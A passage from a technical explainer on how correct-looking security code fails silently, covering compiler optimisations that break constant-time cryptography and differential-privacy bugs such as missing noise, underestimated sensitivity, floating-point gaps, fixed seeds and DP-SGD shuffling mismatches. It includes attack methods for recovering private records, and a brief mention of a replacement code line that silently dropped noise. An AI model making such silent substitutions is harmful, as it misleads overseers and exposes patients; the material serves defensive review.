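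Nadel's account and the Django case are single anecdotes, and neither supports a claim about how AI models behave in general. They also differ in what the model had to detect. Claude Code was dealing with a visible comparison against a login secret, a textbook pattern for a timing attack. In SWE-agent's case a computation was missing, and recognising why that mattered required knowledge of how the rest of Django's login process treats unknown usernames.

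### Compilers that undo constant-time code

A correct constant-time function can still compile to a program that leaks secrets through its running time. A compiler may rearrange code in any way that preserves its functional behaviour, which in languages such as C doesn't include running time. It may therefore replace constant-time code with a faster version whose running time depends on the secret. The compiler gives no warning, and neither a programmer nor an AI model takes part in the substitution.

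Trail of Bits shows how it happens with code that reads one entry from a table without revealing which one. In slightly shortened form, the C code is:

```c
uint64_t result = 0;
for (size_t i = 0; i < 8; i++) {
    uint64_t mask = -(uint64_t)(i == secret_index);
    result |= table[i] & mask;
}
```

The test `i == secret_index` gives 1 or 0. Negating the result produces a mask whose bits are all ones or all zeros, so a bitwise AND with a table entry either keeps the entry or sets it to zero. The loop reads all eight entries and does the same work for each, so its running time should not depend on the secret index.

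Clang, a widely used compiler for C and C++, undoes this in stages. An early optimisation step recognises the mask as a roundabout way of choosing between two values and replaces it with a plain "select" operation. For common desktop and server processors, Clang can turn that into a conditional move, an instruction that takes the same time whichever value it picks. But a later step may replace the conditional move with a jump if the jump is estimated to be faster. When Trail of Bits compiled the table lookup with Clang 20.1.0 at a low optimisation level, the program jumped according to the secret index and read only the matching table entry, which the programmer had written the masks to prevent.

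Well-tested cryptographic libraries have the same problem. Researchers at ETH Zürich studied it in a 2024 paper, *Breaking Bad*. They ran 44,604 experiments with different versions of Clang and GCC and found leaks that the compilers had introduced, according to Trail of Bits' conference slides, *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM* (2025). The number of libraries is 8 in the slides but 19 in the company's later announcement.

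Developers of such libraries can work around this by writing the critical lines in assembly language, but then they need a separate version for each type of processor. They can also disguise the mask so that the optimiser doesn't recognise it, although the next version of the compiler might. Or they can switch optimisation off, which slows down all the surrounding code.

In December 2025, Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* announced a more direct solution for LLVM, the set of compiler components on which Clang and the standard Rust compiler are built. The company had developed a new function, `__builtin_ct_select(condition, a, b)`, which returns `a` or `b` depending on the condition. The compiler keeps it through every stage as a special operation that the optimiser must not turn into a jump, then translates it into a conditional move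 or an equivalent instruction, or into a sequence of masking operations on processors that have neither. In early tests at ETH Zürich, the code stayed constant-time at every optimisation level, with little loss of speed in most cases.

The function prevents only leaks that come from jumps. An attacker can still learn which memory a program has used, and operations such as division can still leak information because they can take longer for some numbers than for others. The function also can't help a programmer who forgets to use it. Discussing the proposal, several developers wanted the compiler to treat "secret" as a data type and reject programs that used secret values unsafely. The maintainer of PuTTY, a program for remote logins, said that a compile error would be better than a silent security hole. Trail of Bits replied that this would mean changing the C language, which was beyond the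 scope of its work.

Trail of Bits first planned to make the compiler stop with an error on processors that did not yet have special support. It later preferred an automatic fallback to masks, while acknowledging that on some processors, such as RISC-V processors, later compiler steps might still turn certain patterns into jumps. The choice resembles the one in BitcoinJS, where the fallback kept programs running but could lose the constant-time guarantee without an error.

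The announcement said that the changes were under review and would appear in a future release of LLVM, but they seem not to have appeared yet. On May 22, 2026, an automatic test report in LLVM's *[ConstantTime][Clang] Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2026) still showed one failure, in the new function's own test. Friedman (2025), who reviewed the same change, was "generally skeptical of this approach" and asked for an entry in the release notes. LLVM's notes for version 23, from August 2026, do not list the operation among the changes to its internal language or its support for particular processors. In late November 2026, LLVM's *Clang (In-Progress) Release Notes* for the upcoming version 24 listed several other new built-in functions, but not this one. Programmers writing cryptographic code in C still have to rely on the workarounds and inspect the compiled program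 to see whether they worked.

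## Missing or too little noise in differential privacy

The clinic's third replacement line published an exact patient count where the original had added noise. Comparing two exact counts can reveal one person's diagnosis, even though neither count names anyone. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) gives the example of a medical database that includes a Mr. X. Someone asks how many people in the database have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. The difference between the answers shows whether Mr. X has the trait. Banning questions about small groups would not prevent this, because both questions are about large groups.

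### The (ε, δ) definition

A program M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The left side is the probability that the program's output falls in S when it runs on D. The right side multiplies the same probability for D′, which might have one patient more or one fewer, by e^ε. All the randomness comes from the program, since the data are fixed. The factor e^ε is about 1.65 at the clinic's privacy budget of 0.5, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 20 when ε is 3.

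The term δ is a small extra allowance, unrelated to the δ(n) in the next-bit test. A program that published the whole database with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0, so δ has to be tiny. The clinic's method doesn't need the allowance, so its δ is zero.

When δ is zero, ε also limits how much an observer's beliefs can change. Suppose an observer thinks a certain patient is equally likely to be in the data or not. The published output can shift those odds from 1:1 to at most e^ε:1, whatever else the observer knows. At ε = 0.5, the observer can become at most 62 percent certain that the patient is in the data. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) applies the same limit to a statistical test for whether someone's data were used. If the test wrongly flags 5 percent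 of absent people, it can correctly flag at most e^ε × 5 percent of those present. This limit is about 8 percent at ε = 0.5 and just under 14 percent at ε = 1. At ε = 3 it reaches 100 percent and no longer restricts the test.

The definition of differential privacy leaves out some harms. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may charge a smoker more, whether or not that smoker took part. Dwork and Roth don't count this as a leak, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without the smoker's record.

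### Sensitivity and the Laplace mechanism

Many different programs can satisfy the definition. For a single number, the usual choice is the Laplace mechanism, which adds noise in proportion to the influence one person can have. The sensitivity of a query f measures that influence:

Δf = the largest value of |f(D) − f(D′)| over all neighbouring datasets

A patient count has a sensitivity of 1, since adding or removing a patient changes it by at most 1. The mechanism computes the exact result and adds a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale λ = Δf/ε. The probability density of the noise at x is

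(1/2λ) × e^(−|x|/λ)

To see why this works, compare how likely a particular output y is under D and under D′. Dividing one density by the other gives

e^((|y − f(D′)| − |y − f(D)|)/λ) ≤ e^(Δf/λ) = e^ε

The inequality holds because the two exact results are at most Δf apart, so their distances from y can't differ by more than that.

At ε = 0.5, the noise added to the clinic's count has a scale of 2. If 412 patients have the diagnosis, the original line of code publishes 415 in about 5.6 percent of runs. If one of those patients had not visited the clinic, it would publish 415 in about 3.4 percent of runs. The ratio of the two probabilities is e^0.5, or about 1.65, which is the maximum that ε = 0.5 allows.

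### Composition and post-processing

Each further release about the same people weakens the guarantee. If the clinic publishes twelve monthly counts, each with ε = 0.5, a patient who is in all of them has a total ε of up to 6, and e^6 is about 403. Researchers call this rule composition. The sum is an upper limit, and more elaborate accounting can often prove a smaller total if a small δ is allowed. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* credits this property with the success of differential privacy, because the greatest threat comes from combining several pieces of information. Dwork and Roth cite a general result that overly accurate answers to too many questions eventually destroy privacy, whatever technique protects the data.

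Post-processing, by contrast, causes no further privacy loss. The clinic can round a noisy count, put it in a chart or combine it with public figures, provided it doesn't use the private records again. It can also change a negative count to zero, although Kifer and colleagues warn that this biases later statistical estimates.

### A query with twice the sensitivity

A program can use the Laplace mechanism with the wrong scale and still produce normal-looking results. NIST's *Differential Privacy Bugs and Why They’re Hard to Find*, published by the US standards agency, gives the example of a program that doubles a count and then adds noise with scale 1/ε. One person can change the doubled count by 2, so the scale should have been 2/ε. Putting Δf = 2 and λ = 1/ε into the limit derived above gives

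e^(Δf/λ) = e^(2/(1/ε)) = e^(2ε)

The program therefore provides only 2ε-differential privacy. No smaller figure is possible, because every output larger than both exact results reaches this limit. At a stated ε of 1, an observer who starts from even odds can reach 7.4:1 (88 percent certainty) instead of 2.7:1 (73 percent). NIST's text describes the faulty program as ε/2-differentially private, but that would mean stronger privacy than intended. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) gives a general rule consistent with this derivation, that a program which underestimates the sensitivity by a factor of c provides only cε-differential privacy.

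NIST prints ten outputs from each program for a true result of 2,000 and ε = 1. The faulty program's outputs range from 1998.9 to 2002.7, and the correct program's from 1996.4 to 2003.6. Any of the twenty numbers could have come from either program. The faulty program's outputs are on average 1.1 away from 2,000, against a long-run average of 1, and the correct program's are 1.6 away, against a long-run average of 2. Ten runs are too few to establish that a program is faulty, since a correct program would average 1.1 or less in about one out of 16 such batches.

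With a thousand runs, the averages would usually be within about 3 percent of their long-run values, and the two programs would be easy to tell apart. But the tester also has to know which value is right. A programmer who wrongly thinks the sensitivity is 1 expects an average distance of 1, measures 1, and concludes that the program is correct, because the test uses the same wrong sensitivity as the code.

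### How programs lose the guarantee

Some programs have no noise at all. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, examined Airavat, a research system for private computation on large datasets, and found a placeholder where its noise routine belonged. An omission on only one path through the code is harder to notice:

```python
if count < 5: return 0
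return round(count + laplace(1 / epsilon))
```

Hiding small counts before adding noise can reveal a person's diagnosis. Suppose a reader knows of four patients with a rare diagnosis and is unsure about one more person. If the web page shows 7, that person must have it, because a count of four would have produced 0. The clinic can avoid this by adding noise first and then hiding small noisy counts, which is only post-processing and so doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

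Programmers also get the sensitivity wrong when they copy a line from one query to another:

```python
total = sum(p.pain_score for p in patients)   # scores from 0 to 10
published = total + laplace(1 / epsilon)
```

Noise scaled for a count is too small for a total that one patient can change by 10. A stated ε of 0.5 is then really 5, so one patient's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148. The right amount of noise also depends on whether neighbouring datasets differ by changing one patient's record or by removing it. Both definitions are common. If body temperatures range from 35 to 42 degrees, changing one patient's reading moves the total by at most 7, while removing the patient can move it by 42. A programmer who scales the noise to 7 but promises to hide whether a patient was in the dataset adds only a sixth of the noise needed.

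Reading the sensitivity from the private data seems to solve this:

```python
largest = max(p.bill for p in patients)
published = sum(p.bill for p in patients) + laplace(largest / epsilon)
```

However, the amount of noise now depends on who is in the file. Suppose one patient has a bill of $200,000, while the others have bills of up to $1,000 that add up to $100,000. At ε = 0.5, the noise has a scale of $400,000 with that patient in the file and $2,000 without. The published total would be negative in about 24 percent of runs with the patient and practically never without, so a negative total reveals that the patient is in the file. Kifer and colleagues advise choosing such limits without looking at the data, or estimating them with a differentially private method, which uses part of the privacy budget.

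Choosing a limit in advance doesn't help if the program never applies it:

```python
LIMIT = 1000
published = sum(p.bill for p in patients) + laplace(LIMIT / epsilon)
```

A $50,000 bill changes this total by 50 times the assumed sensitivity, so the patient's real ε is 25. The program needs to clip each bill to the range from $0 to $1,000 before adding it. Clipping makes the total too low when there are large bills, so someone trying to improve accuracy might remove it. If the test data include only small bills, the tests won't show whether the program clips them.

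A correct line can also run too often:

```python
def show_count():
    return round(count + laplace(1 / epsilon))
```

If the clinic's web page calls this function on every visit, each call adds fresh noise and uses another 0.5 of the privacy budget. A reader who reloads the page 1,000 times and averages the results will typically be within 0.1 of the true count. The clinic should draw the noise once and store the noisy count, which it can show any number of times.

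Large organisations struggle to track the privacy budget. *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy*, by Garfinkel, Abowd and Powazek, lists accounting for every use of the confidential data among the US Census Bureau's problems. Kifer and colleagues consider a single shared budget safest when several research groups query the same data. Separate budgets last longer, but the guarantee then depends on the groups keeping their promise not to pool their results.

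In the last example, the mistake is in the comment:

```python
visits = count_visits("asthma")
published = visits + laplace(1 / epsilon)   # "epsilon = 0.5 for every patient"
```

The noise is enough to hide a single visit, but a patient who came 30 times can change the count by 30, so that patient's real ε is 15. Kifer and colleagues call this weaker protection "action-level" privacy. In their example, an ε of 0.001 for each action gives a user with up to 1,000 actions protection similar to, but weaker than, ordinary protection with ε = 1. For a user with 2,000 actions, the comparable ε is 2.

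Kifer and colleagues describe action-level privacy as a principled compromise when full protection isn't feasible. Facebook used it in a dataset about shared web addresses, with a privacy budget small enough to give 99 percent of users protection similar to user-level privacy. Even that percentage can mislead, because if an organisation with a million users added 99 million fake ones with no actions, every real user could fall in the 1 percent without that protection.

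A similar dispute arose over movement data from 300 million Google Maps users, which Google shared with researchers. The accompanying statement said the data would improve an attacker's certainty about whether someone was in the dataset by at most about 16 percent over a random guess. Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022), in *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice*, applied the same attack model to another mobility dataset and estimated the attacker's certainty at over 90 percent for a typical user. It was 95.4 percent for one of the three researchers, who had made 32 different trips in a week. An attacker who starts from even odds can't reach 95.4 percent unless ε is at least 3. In their reply, Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022) describe the data as highly aggregated. Aggregation removes some risks, but totals can still reveal information about one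 person, as the questions about Mr. X showed.

### Gaps in floating-point noise

A program with the right formula and sensitivity can still leak private information, because computers can't store most real numbers exactly. They use floating-point numbers, which usually keep 53 significant binary digits. To draw Laplace noise, a program typically takes a random number U between 0 and 1, computes λ × ln(U), and picks a sign at random. The random generator can produce only certain values of U. The computed logarithm gives the same result for some of them and never produces certain other results, which leaves gaps in the noise.

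Mironov explains the danger with a simpler case. If the noise added to a count were always an even number, the published figure would be odd exactly when the true count was odd. A reader deciding between 411 and 412 could tell which was the true count, however large the noise was.

Floating-point gaps have the same effect in the last few digits. For two datasets with exact results of 0 and 1 and a noise scale of 3, Mironov found that the output 1.5 + 2 × 2^−52 could come only from 1, and the neighbouring output 1.5 + 3 × 2^−52 only from 0. At scales up to 3, a single output had at least a 35 percent chance of ruling out one of the two datasets. At a scale of one million, where ε should be a negligible 0.000001, the chance was still almost 40 percent.

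An attacker could therefore ask many questions while apparently using almost none of the privacy budget. Mironov attacked PINQ, an early system for private queries, and reconstructed a database of 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries, with a total stated ε below 0.000001. All four general-purpose systems then publicly available had this weakness.

Rounding the noise before adding it doesn't reliably fix the problem. If the noise is always a multiple of 2^−32 and two exact results are 2^−33 apart, their possible outputs never overlap. Mironov's snapping mechanism adds the noise first, then rounds the result to a multiple of a power of two about as large as the noise scale. It also caps extreme values, and Mironov proved that it satisfies differential privacy with a slightly larger ε. The clinic's original line also rounds after adding the noise, which hides the small digits where the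 gaps show. Kifer and colleagues also recommend a lower limit on each query's ε, because very large noise makes the gaps worse.

In *Are We There Yet?*, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) carried out a similar attack on Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, including in privately trained models. Desfontaines (2023) recommends a more general fix, which is to sample as though the computer had unlimited precision and round only at the end.

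### Sums that change too much

Computer arithmetic can also make the sensitivity larger than the formula predicts. Mironov considers a list that starts with 2^30 (about a billion), followed by 2^30 copies of −2^−23. Adding the list from left to right gives the correct total, 2^30 − 128. If the first number is 2^30 + 1 instead, each subtraction is too small to change the running total after rounding, so the total stays at 2^30 + 1. Changing the input by 1 has therefore changed the result by 129.

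Casacuberta and colleagues point out that this example doesn't necessarily break a program's guarantee. The list contains a value of over a billion, so noise calibrated to that range would easily hide a difference of 129. But they found other examples that do break it, involving overflow, rounding and the order of addition. Adding 1 to 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, usually wraps it round to −2,147,483,648. If one more patient pushes a total past that limit, the result changes by over four billion, when the programmer had allowed for a change of 1. Python's own integers don't overflow this way, but the fixed-size integers in NumPy, its popular numerical library, do.

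Every library that Casacuberta and colleagues examined underestimated the sensitivity of such sums before its developers received the findings. The attacks seem to require a carefully chosen query, so they mainly threaten systems that let outsiders write their own queries. A clinic that publishes a few fixed counts in the hundreds faces much less risk.

### Predictable noise

The mathematical definition of differential privacy assumes truly random noise and puts no limit on the adversary's computing power. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (Garfinkel and Leclerc, 2020) notes that a program using a pseudorandom generator may therefore lose more privacy than its ε indicates. Restricting the definition to adversaries with realistic computing power solves this for secure generators, but not for ordinary ones.

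A fixed seed removes the protection completely:

```python
random.seed(42)
published = round(count + laplace(1 / epsilon))
```

A programmer might add the first line so that colleagues can reproduce the figures. If `laplace` draws from Python's `random`, the noise is now the same on every run. Suppose it is 1.7. The clinic publishes 414 for 412 patients in May and 415 for 413 in June. The difference between the published counts is exact, so a reader who knows that only one person joined the clinic in June learns that person's diagnosis without finding the seed. Two processes that start from the same seed and add the same noise to different counts create a similar problem, so Kifer and colleagues advise reviewers to check that parallel generators have different seeds.

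An attacker who finds the seed can subtract the noise. *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy* (Holohan, 2023) reports that people who choose seeds "at random" favour 0, 1, 42 and 1234. Even with a secure generator, an attacker can try every possible 32-bit seed. To recognise the right one, the attacker needs some true counts to compare with the published counts. At ε = 0.5, about a dozen would normally be enough, and a long table might include that many diseases that no patient has, whose true counts are zero.

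If the seed cannot be guessed, noise from the Mersenne Twister is harder to attack than the clinic's reset tokens. A token shows the generator's output directly, while a rounded noisy count reveals only a few bits of it, and only to someone who knows the true count. Kifer and colleagues still class the Mersenne Twister, the default generator in many statistical libraries, as insecure for differential privacy.

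Secure randomness adds computing time at scale. Garfinkel and Leclerc estimated that the 2020 US census would need about 90 terabytes of random bytes, although the underlying data fit into a few tens of gigabytes. Holohan cites comparisons in which secure generators took between 1.5 and 200 times as long per byte as insecure ones. *Efficient derandomization of differentially private counting queries* (Ghentiyala, 2025) studies how to answer many counts with fewer random bits.

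For smaller releases, switching to a secure random number generator can be simple. *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024) reports that the release team found an existing program for generating private data that used the insecure generator in the standard C library. They switched it to the operating system's secure generator.

### Noise with no stated ε

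If a clinic's programmer adds "some noise" to each count without specifying ε, whether the result is private in any defined sense depends on the noise. Mironov writes that adding noise is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for meaningful privacy, and gives the example of "doughnut-shaped" noise proposed for US census data, which changed the figures considerably without achieving differential privacy.

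Leaving out the value of ε doesn't remove the guarantee. Kifer and colleagues explain that for each value of δ, a program has a corresponding ε, which may be infinite. If the clinic's programmer added secure Laplace noise with a scale of 5 to a patient count, the program satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.2, even if nobody has calculated it. That is more private than the original line, which had an ε of 0.5.

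If the programmer adds a random whole number from −3 to 3, each equally likely, a true count of 412 can produce 415 but a true count of 411 can't, so no finite ε works with δ = 0. The program satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/7, but this means one patient's presence can become certain in one run out of seven. By the usual standards that is no protection, even though the published count is wrong in six runs out of seven.

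Noise without a meaningful guarantee may still make real attacks harder. *Anonymization*, a 2024 review of privacy research, reports growing evidence that differential privacy methods can balance privacy and usefulness well even when the formal guarantee is too weak to be meaningful. This evidence covers only the attacks researchers have tried, whereas a proof with a small ε also covers attacks not yet invented. A method without a proof may also depend on secrecy. Garfinkel and Leclerc report that the Census Bureau kept the details of its older technique confidential. The technique swapped data between records, but it had no formal proof of privacy, and it was unclear whether publishing the details would weaken it.

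Buyers of privacy software face the same uncertainty because, as NIST notes, a lack of standards makes the technology hard to use well. In March 2025 NIST published its final advice on judging such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and Lefkovitz. The clinic could start by asking its programmer how the noise is distributed, how much one patient can change the exact result, and how many releases there will be. Someone with the right training could usually calculate ε and δ from the answers. Without those answers, the clinic can truthfully tell patients that it altered the figures, but it has no basis for calling them differentially private.

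## Private model training with a different sampling method from the one analysed

A programmer can state the wrong ε even when the program adds the right amount of noise. Suppose the clinic trains a model on its patients' records to predict who will miss an appointment, and wants to share the model with other clinics. A trained model can reveal information about its training records, so the programmer uses a differentially private training method and states the ε that a standard library computes. If the program picks patients for each training step differently from the way the library assumes, the library has computed ε for a different program from the one the clinic ran.

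### The steps of DP-SGD

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Like ordinary training, it goes through the data in small groups of records called batches. For each record, the program computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to reduce its error on that record. DP-SGD then clips the gradients and adds noise. In simplified Python:

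```python
for batch in batches:
    total = 0
    for patient in batch:
        g = gradient(model, patient)
        total += g * min(1, C / length(g))   # clip
    total += gaussian(sigma * C)             # add noise to every number
    model -= rate * total / 100              # update
```

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C to length C. With C = 1, the program multiplies a gradient of length 5 by 1/5 and leaves one of length 0.8 unchanged. One patient can then change the total by at most C, which is the total's sensitivity. The program adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC, so a larger σ gives more privacy but usually a less accurate model. The last line divides the noisy total by the intended batch size of 100 and uses the result to update the model.

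Separate software called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss from all the steps. It typically takes σ, δ, the number of steps and the batch size as a share of the data, and returns ε. Che and Xu (2026) point out in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* that this guarantee is calculated rather than measured, and that the formulas assume a specific way of choosing the examples for each step.

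### Poisson subsampling and shuffling

If the clinic has 10,000 patients and wants 100 batches of about 100, it can form them in two ways:

```python
# Poisson subsampling
batches = [[p for p in patients if uniform() < 0.01] for step in range(100)]

# Shuffling
shuffle(patients)
batches = [patients[i:i+100] for i in range(0, 10000, 100)]
```

In Poisson subsampling, each patient joins each batch independently with 1 percent probability. Batch sizes vary, and over 100 steps about 37 percent of patients join no batch, 37 percent join one and 26 percent join two or more. Shuffling puts the patients in random order and cuts the list into batches of exactly 100, so each patient is in one batch per epoch (a full pass through the data).

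Both methods make it uncertain which batches contain a given patient. This uncertainty can lower ε, an effect called privacy amplification, but the size of the effect depends on the method.

For Poisson subsampling the calculation is manageable. Take C = 1 and let q be the 1 percent probability. In the worst case, an observer who subtracts everyone else's contribution to a batch is left with a number from N(0, σ²), pure noise, if the patient is not in the data. If the patient is in the data, the number comes from

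(1 − q) × N(0, σ²) + q × N(1, σ²)

The presence of other patients in a batch reveals nothing about whether this patient joined it, so the analysis can ignore them. The steps are also independent, so the accountant can analyse one step and combine T copies of the result.

Shuffling lacks both properties. A patient in batch 7 can't be in batch 8, and the other patients' data can reveal which batch contains the patient in question. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which every other patient contributes −1. The patient in question contributes +1, or 0 if replaced by a blank record. Before noise, 99 of the clinic's batches total −100. The remaining batch totals −98 with the patient and −99 with the blank, so it stands out either way, but by twice as much with the patient.

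Suppose σ is 0.5 and an observer guesses that the patient is in the data whenever the largest noisy total exceeds −98.25. The observer detects the patient in 70 percent of runs and raises a false alarm in 9 percent of runs with the blank. Under Poisson subsampling, the same kind of rule with the same false alarm rate detects the patient in only 20 percent of runs, even if the observer can subtract everyone else's contribution.

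### Shuffled training with a Poisson ε

Many programs shuffle the data but report the ε for Poisson subsampling. Shuffling is faster and simpler. Poisson subsampling picks records at random, which is slow when the data don't fit in memory. It also produces batches of varying size, which machine-learning software handles poorly, and some of that software has to recompile whenever the size changes. Ordinary training pipelines already shuffle, so a programmer who adds clipping and noise to one gets shuffling by default.

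The practice goes back to the original DP-SGD paper. Abadi and colleagues wrote that they shuffled the data for efficiency but assumed independent selection to simplify the analysis, in a passage that Chua and colleagues quote. A 2023 survey by Ponomareva and colleagues called the mismatch "common, though inaccurate". In 2026, Ertan and van Dijk, in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, still described it as what most implementations do.

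Researchers have not always disclosed the mismatch. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) examined two prominent papers from 2022. De and colleagues, who trained image classifiers, stated that they shuffled the data but reported the guarantee for Poisson subsampling. They disclosed this compromise, although readers could not work out how much protection it removed. Li and colleagues, who trained language models, did not mention shuffling, but their code used the default data loader from the machine-learning library PyTorch, and that loader shuffles. This has the form of a silent substitution, probably an unintentional one.

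Checking each component separately would not reveal the fault, because the clipping is correct, the noise has the intended scale, and the accountant's arithmetic is right. Even a test that ran the program thousands of times and measured the noise would pass. To find the problem, a reviewer has to know which sampling method the accountant's calculation is valid for and check whether the code that forms the batches, which may be in a different file, uses that method.

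### Calculated gaps

Nobody has an exact formula for shuffling, but a single bad dataset is enough to prove that ε is at least a certain size. Chua and colleagues used the dataset described above, with one patient at +1 and the rest at −1, and computed how well an observer could do by looking at the largest total. They compared the result with an upper limit for Poisson subsampling from standard accounting software. The table shows some of their results for one epoch:

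| Noise σ | Steps | δ | ε with Poisson subsampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 10^−6 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 10^−5 | at most 0.61 | at least 6.528 |
| 1.3 | 10,000 | 10^−6 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |
| 1.3 | 1,000 | 10^−5 | below 0.092 | above 0.83 |

In the first row, the reported guarantee would limit the change in any output's probability to a factor of about 7, apart from δ, but the real limit is a factor of at least 59,000. Shuffling adds almost no privacy in this setting, since processing the records in a fixed order would give an ε of 10.997.

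The gap can also appear in δ. With σ = 0.4, 10,000 steps and ε = 4, Poisson subsampling gives a δ below 0.000012, which many people would accept, but shuffling gives a δ of at least 0.226.

At large enough values of ε, Poisson subsampling instead needs a larger δ than shuffling does, because it can put the same patient in many batches by chance. The Poisson figure can therefore be too optimistic or too cautious for a program that shuffles, depending on ε.

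### An audit of published settings

Annamalai and colleagues measured the gap by simulating attacks. In each run, the program processes a dataset that contains either a target record or a blank, and an attacker guesses which from the output. If the attacker flags a share α of the blanks by mistake and misses a share β of the real records, then

ε ≥ ln((1 − β − δ)/α)

For example, if δ is negligible and an attacker misses half of the real records but wrongly flags only 1 percent of the blanks, ε is at least 3.9. To allow for chance, the researchers used the upper ends of 95 percent confidence intervals for both error rates.

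They took 101 combinations of noise, batches and epochs from the papers by De and by Li and their colleagues, and collected 10 million observations for each. To save time, they attacked a simplified program that releases the noisy totals without training a model, and they let the attacker choose all the contributions. In about two-thirds of the settings, the measured ε was substantially higher than the Poisson figure. The table includes the largest and the smallest of the gaps they list by dataset:

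| Training data | Noise σ | Batches per epoch | Epochs | Poisson ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.73 | 781 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.79 | 117 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Places-365 (photographs) | 1.00 | 440 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 3.00 | 11 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |

The CIFAR-10 gap is only 2 percent, in a setting with much more noise and only 11 batches per epoch.

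The researchers also attacked real training runs of small models. In one, a model trained on clothing images had a Poisson ε of 1.0, and the attacker could insert the target's gradient and one other gradient in each batch. The measured ε was 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. An audit gives only a lower limit on ε, so the second figure doesn't confirm the guarantee, and the researchers think their attack was weaker on large batches.

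When the attacker could insert only the target's gradient, the measured ε stayed below the Poisson figure in every setting the audit tested. Even this attacker could see the model after each step, while an outsider would see only the finished model. The audit therefore doesn't show that outsiders can extract records from published models, but it does show that some published values of ε are wrong, because a differential privacy guarantee must also hold against the strongest attackers.

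Small changes to the shuffling code can weaken privacy further. Both of these lines produce batches in random order:

```python
dataset.shuffle(10000).batch(100)   # shuffle the patients, then cut
dataset.batch(100).shuffle(100)     # cut, then shuffle the batches
```

The second line keeps patients who are adjacent in the file in the same batch. Annamalai and colleagues found this order in about 290 public files on GitHub, against about 10,800 with the first order, all in code for training without privacy. When they tested it in private training with a Poisson ε of 0.1, they measured an ε of 1.00, compared with 0.09 for the first order. Some programs save memory by shuffling only part of the data at a time. Shuffling 1,000 of 10,000 records at a time gave an ε of 0.29.

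### Matching the sampling to the formula

The direct solution is to use Poisson subsampling. Opacus, a library for private training in PyTorch, offers it, but its version works well only when the program can access any record quickly. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for very large datasets. The program randomly chooses which batches each record will join, and a cluster of computers then groups the records by batch. To keep the batch size fixed, the program drops surplus records from large batches and fills small ones with dummy records that have no effect. Dropping records slightly increases δ, and the privacy accountant includes this increase.

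The researchers tested the method on an advertising dataset of about 46 million examples. At the same noise level, private models trained with Poisson subsampling were about as accurate as those trained with shuffling, so switching to Poisson subsampling to make the reported ε true barely reduced accuracy. They also trained shuffled models with the least noise that shuffling could need for the stated ε, though it may need more. Those models did worse than the Poisson ones at small values of ε and slightly better at large ones.

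A programmer who wants to keep shuffling can report the ε for a fixed order, since shuffling never gives worse privacy than a fixed order. In the first row of the earlier table, the reported ε would be 10.997 instead of 1.96. Researchers have proved other upper limits on ε for shuffling, but Chua and colleagues found them no better than the fixed-order figure in many settings. In September 2026, Che and Xu still described tight accounting for shuffling as an open problem.

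Ertan and van Dijk proved a simpler but less complete result about one epoch with M shuffled batches. Strong privacy requires

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

The minimum σ is 0.23 for 10,000 batches and falls only to 0.19 for a million. With 10,000 batches and σ below 0.23, an attacker can keep both error rates at or below about 27 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Meeting the minimum does not make a program private. With 10,000 batches, σ = 0.5 still gives an ε above 10.99. A similar limit applies to Poisson subsampling, so correct sampling doesn't remove the need for noise. In the researchers' experiments, even the minimum noise made models substantially less accurate.

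Random allocation, a newer sampling method, keeps much of the convenience of shuffling and is easier to analyse. It assigns each patient independently and at random to one of the 100 batches, or to a fixed number of them. Batch sizes vary slightly, so the other patients' positions don't reveal where a given patient is. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (2024) reports accuracy similar to shuffling and privacy similar to Poisson subsampling in practical settings. In *Less Random, More Private*, Dong and Özgür (2026) tested more than 60 configurations and found that random allocation needed up to 9.6 percent less noise than Poisson subsampling for the same guarantee. They attribute the advantage to each record being used a fixed number of times.

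Accountants for random allocation now exist. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) describes one that performs its central calculation for a large training run in 0.012 seconds. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) gives conservative formulas for a single epoch that a programmer can evaluate directly. With σ = 1, their formula requires about 1.14 million batches and 11.4 million records to keep an attacker within 0.01 of random guessing.

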